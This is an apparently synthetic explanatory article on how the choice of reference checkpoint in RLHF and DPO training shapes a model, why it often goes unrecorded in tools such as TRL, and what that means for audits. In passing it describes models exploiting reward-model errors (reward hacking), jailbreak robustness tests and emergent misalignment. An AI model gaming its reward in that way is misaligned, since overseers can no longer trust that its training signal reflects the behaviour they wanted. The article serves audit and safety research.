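# Auditing alignment training when the reference checkpoint was not recorded

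## Reference models, checkpoints and what an audit examines

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on. Much alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model helpful, honest and safe, uses an earlier checkpoint as a reference model. Throughout this process, training compares the changing model with the reference model and penalizes it for moving away. The finished model therefore depends on the reference model's weights as well as the weights that training modified. If the training record omits the reference checkpoint, anyone who later audits the model, or investigates something it did wrong,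 is missing one of the inputs that produced it.

### From pretraining to preference training

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no particular habit of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. Preference training usually follows, and it uses a comparison or a score as the signal instead of a correct answer.

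*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A newer branch, RL with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automated check, such as whether code passes its tests.

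### The KL penalty

A reward model is an approximation, fitted to the sort of answers that people compared. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual warning: a language model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, lists what this looks like, including mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in wildly wrong answers, repeated text, switches of language and an excess of special characters. The common remedy is to subtract a cost that grows as the model drifts from the reference model. Training then maximises

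$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer to it. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has weights $\theta$ and gives that answer probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and sampled answers. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, has fixed weights. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers sampled from the model in training. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and large when the model in training gives high probability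 to text that the reference model gives low probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

In practice, the training program samples an answer, runs both models over it and subtracts one set of log-probabilities from the other, so the reference model supplies a log-probability for every token that training scores. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this comparison keeps the model being trained near the text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

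The objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows how deep the dependence goes:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The ideal trained model is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers, and the smaller $\beta$ is, the larger the shift. An answer that the reference model could never give stays impossible whatever its reward. The weights from which training began do not appear in the formula, so in theory they do not affect the result. In practice they do, because real training stops well short of the ideal solution.

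### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from that solution and removes the reward model. Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward of an answer as $\beta$ times the log of the trained model's probability for it divided by the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options, only the difference between two rewards matters, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that a program can compute directly from pairs of answers:

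$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

$\Delta_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the better answer $y_w$'s probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model. $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the worse answer $y_l$. Training lowers the loss by increasing $\Delta_w$ relative to $\Delta_l$. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted as the probability of preferring the better answer.

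The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, the score that a DPO-trained model can be read as having learned. Calculating it requires knowing the reference model. Suppose a trained model gives the better of two answers a probability of 0.02 and the worse one 0.01. If the reference model gave both answers 0.01, the better answer has the higher implicit reward. If the reference model instead gave them 0.04 and 0.01, the same trained model's implicit reward is negative for the better answer and zero for the worse one, which reverses the ranking. Finding out whether training with a different reference would have produced a noticeably different model requires an experiment.

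The size of $\beta$ means little without the formula it appears in. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model family, gives $\beta=25$ for one DPO stage of its 70-billion-parameter model and $\beta=0.1$ for the next. The first stage used a version of the loss that divides log-probabilities by answer length, so the two figures are on different scales. The letter can also stand for something else. In *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, $\beta=2$ is a cut-off for discarding tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training software, and the reasoning stage that uses it has no KL penalty.

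### Four roles for one set of weights

A single checkpoint file in a training run may fit several of the following descriptions. The *base model* is what pretraining produced. The *starting checkpoint* holds the weights from which a given stage begins. The *reference model* is the model against which that stage measures and penalises change, and the *anchor checkpoint* is the specific set of saved weights used as the reference model in a particular run. The *released checkpoint* is the one that users download or that a company serves to them.

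The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes, so the two are easy to confuse. But the mathematics doesn't require them to be the same. Lambert mentions earlier RL checkpoints as an alternative. When Rafailov and colleagues had preference data but not the SFT model that had generated it, they made a reference model by training on the preferred answers. According to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), some iterative methods use the current state of the model being trained as the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies "reference resets", in which the program replaces the reference model at intervals, so a single run has several anchor checkpoints.

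The word "base" is also ambiguous. Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" to mean the SFT model, whereas *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "base model" for whatever anchors the penalty. A log entry of "KL to base" could therefore mean either the pretrained model or the SFT model. Even the pretrained model can be ambiguous. The InternLM2 family has two published candidates at the 7-billion size, internlm2-base-7b and internlm2-7b, which are separated by additional pretraining. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares models across training stages, used the SFT model's documentation to establish that internlm2-base-7b was the parent.

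The table below illustrates these roles with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from AI2, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its intermediate checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the model's repositories in order on Hugging Face, the main public host for model files. The starting point given for each stage follows a rerun of the same training sequence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). The reference column is inferred from the usual practice of freezing the starting model.

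| Stage | Starting checkpoint | Reference model, if the run followed usual practice | Checkpoint produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | OLMo-2-0425-1B (the base model) | none | OLMo-2-0425-1B-SFT |
| DPO | OLMo-2-0425-1B-SFT | OLMo-2-0425-1B-SFT | OLMo-2-0425-1B-DPO |
| First RL stage | OLMo-2-0425-1B-DPO | OLMo-2-0425-1B-DPO | OLMo-2-0425-1B-RLVR1 |
| Second RL stage | OLMo-2-0425-1B-RLVR1 | OLMo-2-0425-1B-RLVR1 | OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct |

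The last file, OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, is the finished model, though AI2 has released the other four too. A guess about the reference checkpoint could most easily be wrong for the second RL stage, because a developer who wanted to limit total drift across both RL stages might have kept the DPO checkpoint as the reference throughout. The records would list the same starting checkpoint, dataset and KL coefficient (0.01 in the rerun) either way.

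Released checkpoints can come from different training stages even within one model family. For Apertus 1.5, the developers released the 8-billion-parameter model after a last stage of training on the project's charter of values, but for the 70-billion-parameter model they released the checkpoint from the stage before.

### Audits, investigations, model cards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as a third party's rigorous evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and rigorous verification of its claims about safety and security. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an audit should establish whether something is true of the model or the company, using evidence beyond the developer's own assertions.

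An incident investigation should work backwards from a failure to establish what happened, what caused it, and whether the same cause is still present in that model or in others from the same training. The Apertus team did a modest version of this. The charter stage at first made the 70-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics, so they left the stage out of the release. They later found that the stage itself was not at fault. The DPO run and the charter run had used inconsistent settings for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and training was stable once the settings were fixed. The team had decided what to release based on the wrong cause, and correcting the mistake depended on being able to compare the configurations of the two runs.

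A model card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model. It should let an outsider learn which model this is, what it came from, what it is for, and how it performed in which tests. The InternLM2 card identified the SFT model's origin by naming its parent.

All three can fail because of an *untracked dependency*, something that affected the result but that the record does not identify well enough to retrieve exactly. In ordinary software, this happens when build instructions name a library, which is code that other people wrote and continue to change, but not its version. A year later the same instructions fetch newer code, the rebuilt program behaves differently, and nobody can say which version went into the original. A reference model can be untracked in the same way. "The SFT model" describes a role, and a project may have produced dozens of files that fit it. A repository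 name is more specific, but the owner can change what the repository holds. *Answering in the User's Variety* ties each checkpoint it used to a snapshot hash, which identifies one fixed state of the repository, so the exact checkpoint can be retrieved for as long as someone keeps the files.

The reference model is more likely to go unrecorded than the starting checkpoint, because someone has to specify which model to train, but software defaults can supply the reference. Some developers publish enough to avoid the problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), AI2's report on its model family of the same name, describes a release that includes every stage, checkpoint and dependency. Others withhold even the base model. According to the same report, none has been released for Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model.

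### Runs without a reference model

When $\beta=0$, the reference model drops out of the objective, so the result does not depend on it, whether or not it was recorded. Much current training works this way. GLM-5's developers removed the KL term from their reasoning stage to speed up improvement. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training models to operate a computer terminal, sets the coefficient to zero. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports RL runs with neither a penalty nor a reference model. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as further examples.

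Lambert's chapter nevertheless describes the KL penalty as a feature of most RLHF systems in 2026. The two statements are compatible because they concern different sources of reward. RLHF keeps the penalty because models can learn to exploit a reward model. Verifiable rewards are much harder to exploit, and in long tasks with tools the more pressing problem is a mismatch between the model that generates the text and the model that learns from it. The division is not strict, though. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (November 2026), which studied mathematics and coding models, still used a penalty of $\beta=0.04$ against the frozen starting model. Standard DPO always needs a reference model.

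Even a very weak penalty can affect the result. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small model to write database queries. In a run with no penalty, the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy later levelled off. A second run used $\beta=0.005$ for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero from then on, and its accuracy kept improving well past that point. A record of only the final setting would show $\beta=0$, although a reference model had helped to shape the result. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and assume that a reference model influenced training when it was used only for measurement. Lambert shows a run on OLMo 2 7B that logs the KL divergence from a reference model throughout while $\beta$ is zero. Without that reference model, an auditor could not check the curve but would lose nothing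 needed to explain the weights.

A model trained without the penalty can still depend on earlier checkpoints. GLM-5's final stage is distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of another, its teacher, and the teachers are the final checkpoints of GLM-5's own earlier stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distillation from more than ten teachers. Its developers trained separate specialists for different domains, then merged their abilities into one model by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each teacher. Each term measures the same quantity as the KL penalty, with a teacher in place of the reference model, but its purpose is to move the model towards the teacher rather than to limit drift. To reconstruct that stage exactly, an investigator would need every teacher's saved weights and its coefficient in the sum.

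## How the choice of reference model changes the trained model

Two developers could start from the same checkpoint, train on the same data with the same β, and end up with different models because they froze different weights as the reference. If training reaches its optimum, algebra gives the exact size of the difference. Real runs stop earlier, so the evidence about them comes from experiments that swap the reference model. Most of these experiments measure how helpful the trained model is, and very few measure whether it refuses dangerous requests.

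### Deriving the optimum

It is enough to solve the penalised objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, for a single prompt $x$. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ that maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reward $r$ is the same number as $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

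$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Its values are never negative, but they do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum,

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

gives $\pi^{*}$, the solution stated earlier. In terms of $\pi^{*}$, the objective becomes

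$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the reference probabilities, the rewards and β, but not on $\pi$, so training can raise the objective only by reducing the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The objective is therefore highest at $\pi=\pi^{*}$, where the trained probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

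For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends only on the rewards and β, so the trained model's odds are proportional to the reference model's.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) apply the same steps to an objective that has no reference model and instead rewards varied output. The optimum is then proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ alone, as if a reference model had given every possible answer the same probability. In this sense, removing the reference amounts to choosing a uniform one, which is an odd choice because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish.

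### Two anchors, one reward

Suppose a dangerous request has only two possible answers, a harmful one and a refusal. Anchor checkpoint A gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, and B gives it 20% of the time. The refusal earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. The refusal's probability is then multiplied by $\exp(1/0.5)=e^{2}\approx 7.39$ before rescaling.

With A, the two answers have weights of 0.01 and 0.99 × 7.39 ≈ 7.32, so the harmful answer's share is 0.01 / 7.33, or about 0.14%. With B, the weights are 0.20 and 0.80 × 7.39 ≈ 5.91, so the harmful answer's share is 0.20 / 6.11, or about 3.3%. Training has made both models much less likely than their anchors to give the harmful answer, but over a thousand such requests, the model anchored to A gives one or two harmful answers and the model anchored to B about 33.

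A different β changes both figures:

| β | Harmful answers with anchor A | Harmful answers with anchor B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61% | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 0.001% |

In every row, the odds of a harmful answer are about 25 times higher with B than with A, the same ratio as in the anchors. Only a different reward could close the gap. At β = 0.5, the reward for the refusal would have to exceed the reward for the harmful answer by about 2.6 units, instead of 1, for a model anchored to B to reach the same odds as the model anchored to A.

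### Swapping only the reference model

The example assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward is known exactly, and neither holds in a real run. Liu and colleagues ran an early controlled test with DPO. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, mistral-7b-sft-beta (which they shorten to mistral-7b) and AI2's tulu-2-7b (a descendant of Llama 2), on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 answer pairs scored by GPT-4. For each model, they kept the starting checkpoint and the data fixed and varied the reference model, using either the SFT model itself, as is usual, or one of two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct.

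The scores come from AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of 804 instructions. GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own, and the score is the model's win rate, adjusted for GPT-4's tendency to favour long answers. Before DPO, mistral-7b scored 7.57 and tulu-2-7b scored 8.50.

| Starting checkpoint | β | Reference: itself | Reference: Mistral v0.2 | Reference: Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulu-2-7b | 0.1 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
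| tulu-2-7b | 0.01 | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
| mistral-7b | 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 |
| mistral-7b | 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 |

At β = 0.1, the same starting checkpoint and dataset produced a model that scored 9.38, one that scored 10.31 or one whose output had broken down, depending on the reference model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for most of its own scores on this benchmark, so the 0.93-point gap between the two scores could be chance. The breakdown is less likely to be chance, since it recurred at each of the three smallest values of β that Liu and colleagues tried with that reference. For mistral-7b at β = 0.1, the best and worst references gave scores 8.6 points apart, far more than chance would explain.

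A stronger reference model was not reliably a better one. Llama 3 70B scores 34.40 on the benchmark by itself and Mistral v0.2 scores 20.55, yet mistral-7b did best with Mistral v0.2 and, at β = 0.1, did worse with Llama 3 than with its own frozen copy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model in training. Mistral v0.2 and mistral-7b come from the same base model, which fits. The explanation is weaker for tulu-2-7b and Llama 3, which belong to one developer's series but do not even split text into the same tokens. (DPO can still use such a pair, because it needs only the total log-probability of each answer.)

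The best β also changed with the reference model. It was 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference, and 1.0 when each used the outside reference that suited it best. Reusing a β in another run therefore imposes the same constraint only if the reference model is also the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested mistral-7b with the SFT model as the reference, but had the reference score each answer without seeing the prompt. The best score fell from 16.25 to 13.63. Removing the reference gave 12.84, with answers about twice as long. A complete description of the reference therefore needs to include the text it receives as well as its weights, because both affect the result.

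Llama 3 70B is very different from tulu-2-7b. An incomplete training record is more likely to leave someone choosing between similar models, such as two checkpoints from one project, and here the differences look smaller. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then trained the original checkpoint again on the same data with the DPO-trained model as the reference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 36.3 on AlpacaEval2 with the SFT model as reference and 39.3 with the DPO-trained one. Extra training does not explain the gain, because a second pass over the data with the SFT reference, which used the same amount of computing, gave 35.2. The scores of three other models rose by between 1.1 and 2.6 points. However, Pan and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate separately for each reference, so their figures compare the best results for each reference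 and do not show what happens if a developer changes only the reference.

For their most relevant test of closely related reference models, they split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a reference model on each, starting both from the same 3-billion-parameter SFT model. When the final training used the first half, the trained model scored 13.9 with the reference trained on that half and 12.9 with the other reference. When the final training used the second half, the scores were 14.1 and 13.8. Differences of this size could be noise. But the scores measure average helpfulness, so they provide little evidence about a rare behaviour on which two similar checkpoints happen to differ, as A and B do in the example.

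### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Part of the effect comes from the way the reference model decides which training examples count. Write $m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ for the trained model's margin between the better answer and the worse one, and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's margin. DPO's loss depends on $m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and each pair pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to

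$$w=\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

When the starting checkpoint is also the reference, every pair begins with $w=0.5$. A pair's $w$ then shrinks as the trained model improves on the reference, whether or not the model gets that pair right. Pan and colleagues therefore describe the reference model as a "data weight adjuster".

Liu and colleagues measured this effect using held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that each DPO-trained model ranked correctly, first by its implicit reward, which includes the reference model, and then by its own probabilities alone. Each SFT model served as the reference for its own DPO training.

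| β | Implicit reward, mistral-7b | Implicit reward, tulu-2-7b | Own probabilities, mistral-7b | Own probabilities, tulu-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 77.3% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 77.8% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 75.8% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 75.0% | 70.4% | 68.0% |

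At β = 0.1, mistral-7b's implicit reward ranked the better answer higher 71.8% of the time, while its own probabilities did no better than chance. Users get text generated from those probabilities, without the reference model. The model had learned to favour the better answers *more than its reference did*, but the reference ranked most pairs wrongly, so this was often not enough to put the better answer first.

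Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction" and give an example with β = 1, $m_{\mathrm{ref}}=-3$ and $m_\theta=-1$. The worse answer is about 20 times as probable as the better one under the reference, and still 2.7 times as probable under the model in training. Because the model is less wrong than the reference, the weight on the pair has already fallen to 0.12. With a neutral reference, which gives both answers the same probability, the weight would be 0.73.

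Reference models commonly misrank training pairs. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference models derived from Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback training pairs: the base model, an SFT model, and a model that had already had preference training. References with more training misranked fewer pairs, but even the best misranked about 45%.

Their remedy, HyPO, replaces $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative, so the reference has no effect on pairs it ranks wrongly. In a comparison with identical starting checkpoints and settings, the trained model's own probabilities ranked 60.4% of pairs correctly with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO. The full method beat DPO by a relative average of 41.2% across two benchmarks and four starting models, but it also includes an already aligned reference model and an added margin. When Yuan and colleagues put the ordinary SFT model back as the reference and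 kept the other parts, four AlpacaEval2 scores fell by an average of 4.1 points, out of the full method's 8.9-point advantage over DPO. The length-adjusted score of the model trained from base Llama-3-8B fell from 34.7 to 29.3.

*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that when the reference model fits human preferences poorly, ambiguous pairs can dominate the training signal. But the reference model is sometimes right when it disagrees with the data. Yuan and colleagues point out that some labels are wrong, and that in those cases HyPO would push the model hard towards the wrong answer, whereas DPO would have held it back.

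### One checkpoint as both start and reference

In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a decision developers face more often, namely which SFT checkpoint to start preference training from. Developers usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, meaning the one that best predicts held-out example answers. Li and colleagues found that this choice often fails, because predicting good answers is a different skill from telling better answers from worse ones. They propose a score that estimates, without further training, how well a checkpoint already agrees with the preference data. Choosing by that score raised the length-adjusted win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms on a widely used training recipe.

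That is a large effect for a choice that might appear in a training record only as "the SFT model". But the chosen checkpoint was both the starting checkpoint and the reference model, so the result does not show how much the reference matters. A better starting point could account for all of the gain or very little of it.

The same limit applies to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025), but its experiments show most clearly how a reference model can keep the trained model from learning some behaviours. Developers often distil a large model into a small one and then align the small one, using a copy from before alignment as the reference. Distillation tends to lose rare behaviours. If a desirable answer has almost no probability under the reference, the model in training hardly ever samples it, and when it does, the KL penalty can outweigh the reward.

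Cha and Cho first tested this with a toy distribution that had eight clusters of points, one of which earned the reward. They either aligned a six-cluster model and then distilled it, or aligned a model that had already been distilled to three or four clusters. Both final models were the same size. Across 20 random seeds and three training methods, including DPO, aligning before distilling gave higher reward and steadier results in almost every setting. They found the same pattern in small SmolLM2 language models over three seeds.

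### Early stopping, weak penalties and long runs

Real training cannot exactly match the formula for the optimum, and there is good reason to think the result is often far from it. In a typical preference dataset, each pair has a single label, so DPO's loss keeps falling no matter how much training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. The loss never reaches a minimum, so the result depends on when the developer stops training.

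Suppose that each round of training reached its optimum and that its result then became the next reference. Every round would multiply the odds by the same factor, so $k$ rounds at β would end exactly where a single round at $\beta/k$ does. In the example, five rounds at 0.5 would give the bottom row of the table. In practice, the two approaches gave different results when Gorbatovski and colleagues tried them on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. At large distances from the SFT model, runs with updated references gave better answers than runs at the same distance that only lowered β. With the reference replaced every 32 steps, a larger model, Llama-3-8B, scored 27.7 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 18.2 for ordinary DPO in another team's run of the same set-up. At that rate, one pass over the data uses about 15 reference checkpoints.

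Stopping training early gives the starting checkpoint more influence and the reference less. When a run starts from its own reference, the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the penalty has no effect until the model moves away from the reference. A very short run would produce much the same model with or without the penalty. If the reference differs from the starting checkpoint, the penalty affects training from the first update.

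The starting checkpoint may well matter more than the reference. With the best β for each combination of the two, every run that Liu and colleagues started from mistral-7b (15.37 to 20.25) scored higher than every run they started from tulu-2-7b (7.85 to 11.17). The order reversed at β = 1 with Llama 3 as the reference, where tulu-2-7b scored 11.17 and mistral-7b 9.59. These two starting checkpoints also come from different base models and different SFT data, which is a much bigger change than picking another checkpoint from the same project. The reference also had a sizable effect. Changing it moved the best score for mistral-7b by 4.9 points, compared with the 5.8 points that separated the two starting checkpoints when each served as its own reference. An investigator who had to choose would still want to identify the starting checkpoint first.

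A small β reduces the reference model's effect in absolute terms but not necessarily in relative terms. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 makes harmful answers so rare that a test might never show the difference between A and B, although the ratio between their rates of harmful answers hardly changes. Experimental results are mixed. For mistral-7b, the gap between the best and worst reference shrank from 8.6 points at β = 0.1 to 1.8 at β = 0.01, but widened again to 3.6 at 0.005. For tulu-2-7b, the Mistral reference still caused a breakdown at the smallest values of β. A weak penalty also causes instability. Liu and colleagues found that it let the probabilities of a few tokens shift enormously, especially the token that ends an answer, which made the answers longer.

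As long as β stays above zero and the reference stays fixed, longer training should bring the model closer to the optimum, which depends on the reference and not on the starting checkpoint. In Cha and Cho's toy experiment, the reward of models anchored to a poor reference levelled off early, and extra training did not help. Long reinforcement learning loosens the original anchor when developers also lower β to zero or keep replacing the reference, as many now do. All of these experiments are much shorter than the reinforcement learning that leading laboratories run in 2026, so it is unclear how much of an early anchor's effect survives there.

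### Refusals and other safety behaviour

The experiments described so far measure helpfulness or, in Cha and Cho's case, an artificial reward. Gorbatovski and colleagues come closest to testing safety while changing only the reference. They took 150 provocative prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless dialogue and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including harmlessness. Models trained with an updated reference did better than models trained with a fixed one, and at the best update settings the confidence intervals excluded an even chance. They also tested robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. But they compared an updated reference with a fixed one, not two fixed references such as A and B.

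Other studies measure safety but don't isolate the effect of the reference model. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) applied DPO with the same safety preference data to a Mistral model and a Llama 3 model, then tested both on 500 harmful instructions. The Mistral model gave safe responses 45.2% of the time and the Llama 3 model 78.3%, but the two runs differed in base model, starting checkpoint and reference model. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) trained for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate stages, in both orders, but didn't test the reference model by itself. Zhu and colleagues also report harmlessness, but their method changes how training uses the answer pairs and leaves the reference model unchanged.

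*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer and when a request is unsafe. Training on safety first and knowledge second produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general ability. The opposite order produced both kinds of refusal without that loss. The checkpoint a training stage starts from can therefore change how the model refuses afterward, even when the two training methods are the same.

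There is also evidence that a KL penalty can preserve safe behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that penalising drift from the reference model suppresses this effect, although a small amount of further training without the penalty can bring the misbehaviour back. The penalty also made it significantly harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that differed from its existing behaviour. Both results fit the formula, in which the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model's behaviour, good or bad. They come from comparing training with and without the penalty. There appears to be no published experiment that keeps the starting checkpoint and data fixed, replaces the frozen reference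 model with one that refuses less often, and counts the trained model's refusals.

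## How training software leaves the reference model unrecorded

A working DPO script can be a few lines long and name only one model. *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, opens with a script that gives the trainer a model name, Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B, and a dataset. DPO also needs a reference model, which a script can choose through the optional argument `ref_model`. If that argument is empty, the trainer uses "the model state before DPO training starts". This default is right for most runs. But because nobody typed the reference model's name, a log or saved script has no name to preserve, and an auditor has to work out the reference from the library's rules.

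### What TRL's configuration contains

TRL saves its training settings with the trained weights, in an object called DPOConfig, but the user passes the models to the trainer separately. In the 2026 documentation, DPOConfig has well over a hundred fields. Six control how the trainer uses the reference model: β, two settings for computing its probabilities in advance, and three for updating it during training. No field contains the reference model's name or weights. Someone with only the saved configuration could learn that β was 0.1, but not which model the penalty was measured from.

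The starting checkpoint isn't in DPOConfig either, but it tends to be recorded elsewhere. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, can write a model card that gives the base model and any quantization (storage of the weights at reduced numerical precision). Hugging Face's list of what PEFT adds to the card doesn't mention a reference model.

Even β may come from a default. A DPO script that doesn't set it uses 0.1. For group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, Hugging Face's TRL library sets β to zero by default. Since ingambe's *GRPO* (2025), a code change that TRL adopted that February, the library has not loaded a reference model when β is zero. So a script that mentions neither β nor a reference may or may not depend on a second set of weights.

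### Adapters and the model beneath them

An adapter leaves the underlying weights unchanged, so a program can recover the original model by switching the adapter off. This saves a lot of memory in DPO, because the same copy of the large model can be trained with the adapter on and used as the reference with it off. In *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb*, alvarobartt pointed this out to the maintainer of a tutorial notebook that loaded a reference model explicitly. Other users had hit errors or run out of memory and deleted the reference model from their copies, and the maintainer then updated the notebook. The advice was sound, but the change removed the only line of code that named the reference.

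Training software can get the reference model by switching off the LoRA adapter. This works for a new adapter because it normally has no effect when training begins, so switching it off gives back the starting checkpoint. But if the SFT stage also trained an adapter and the developer continues training that adapter with DPO, switching it off also removes the SFT and leaves the base model.

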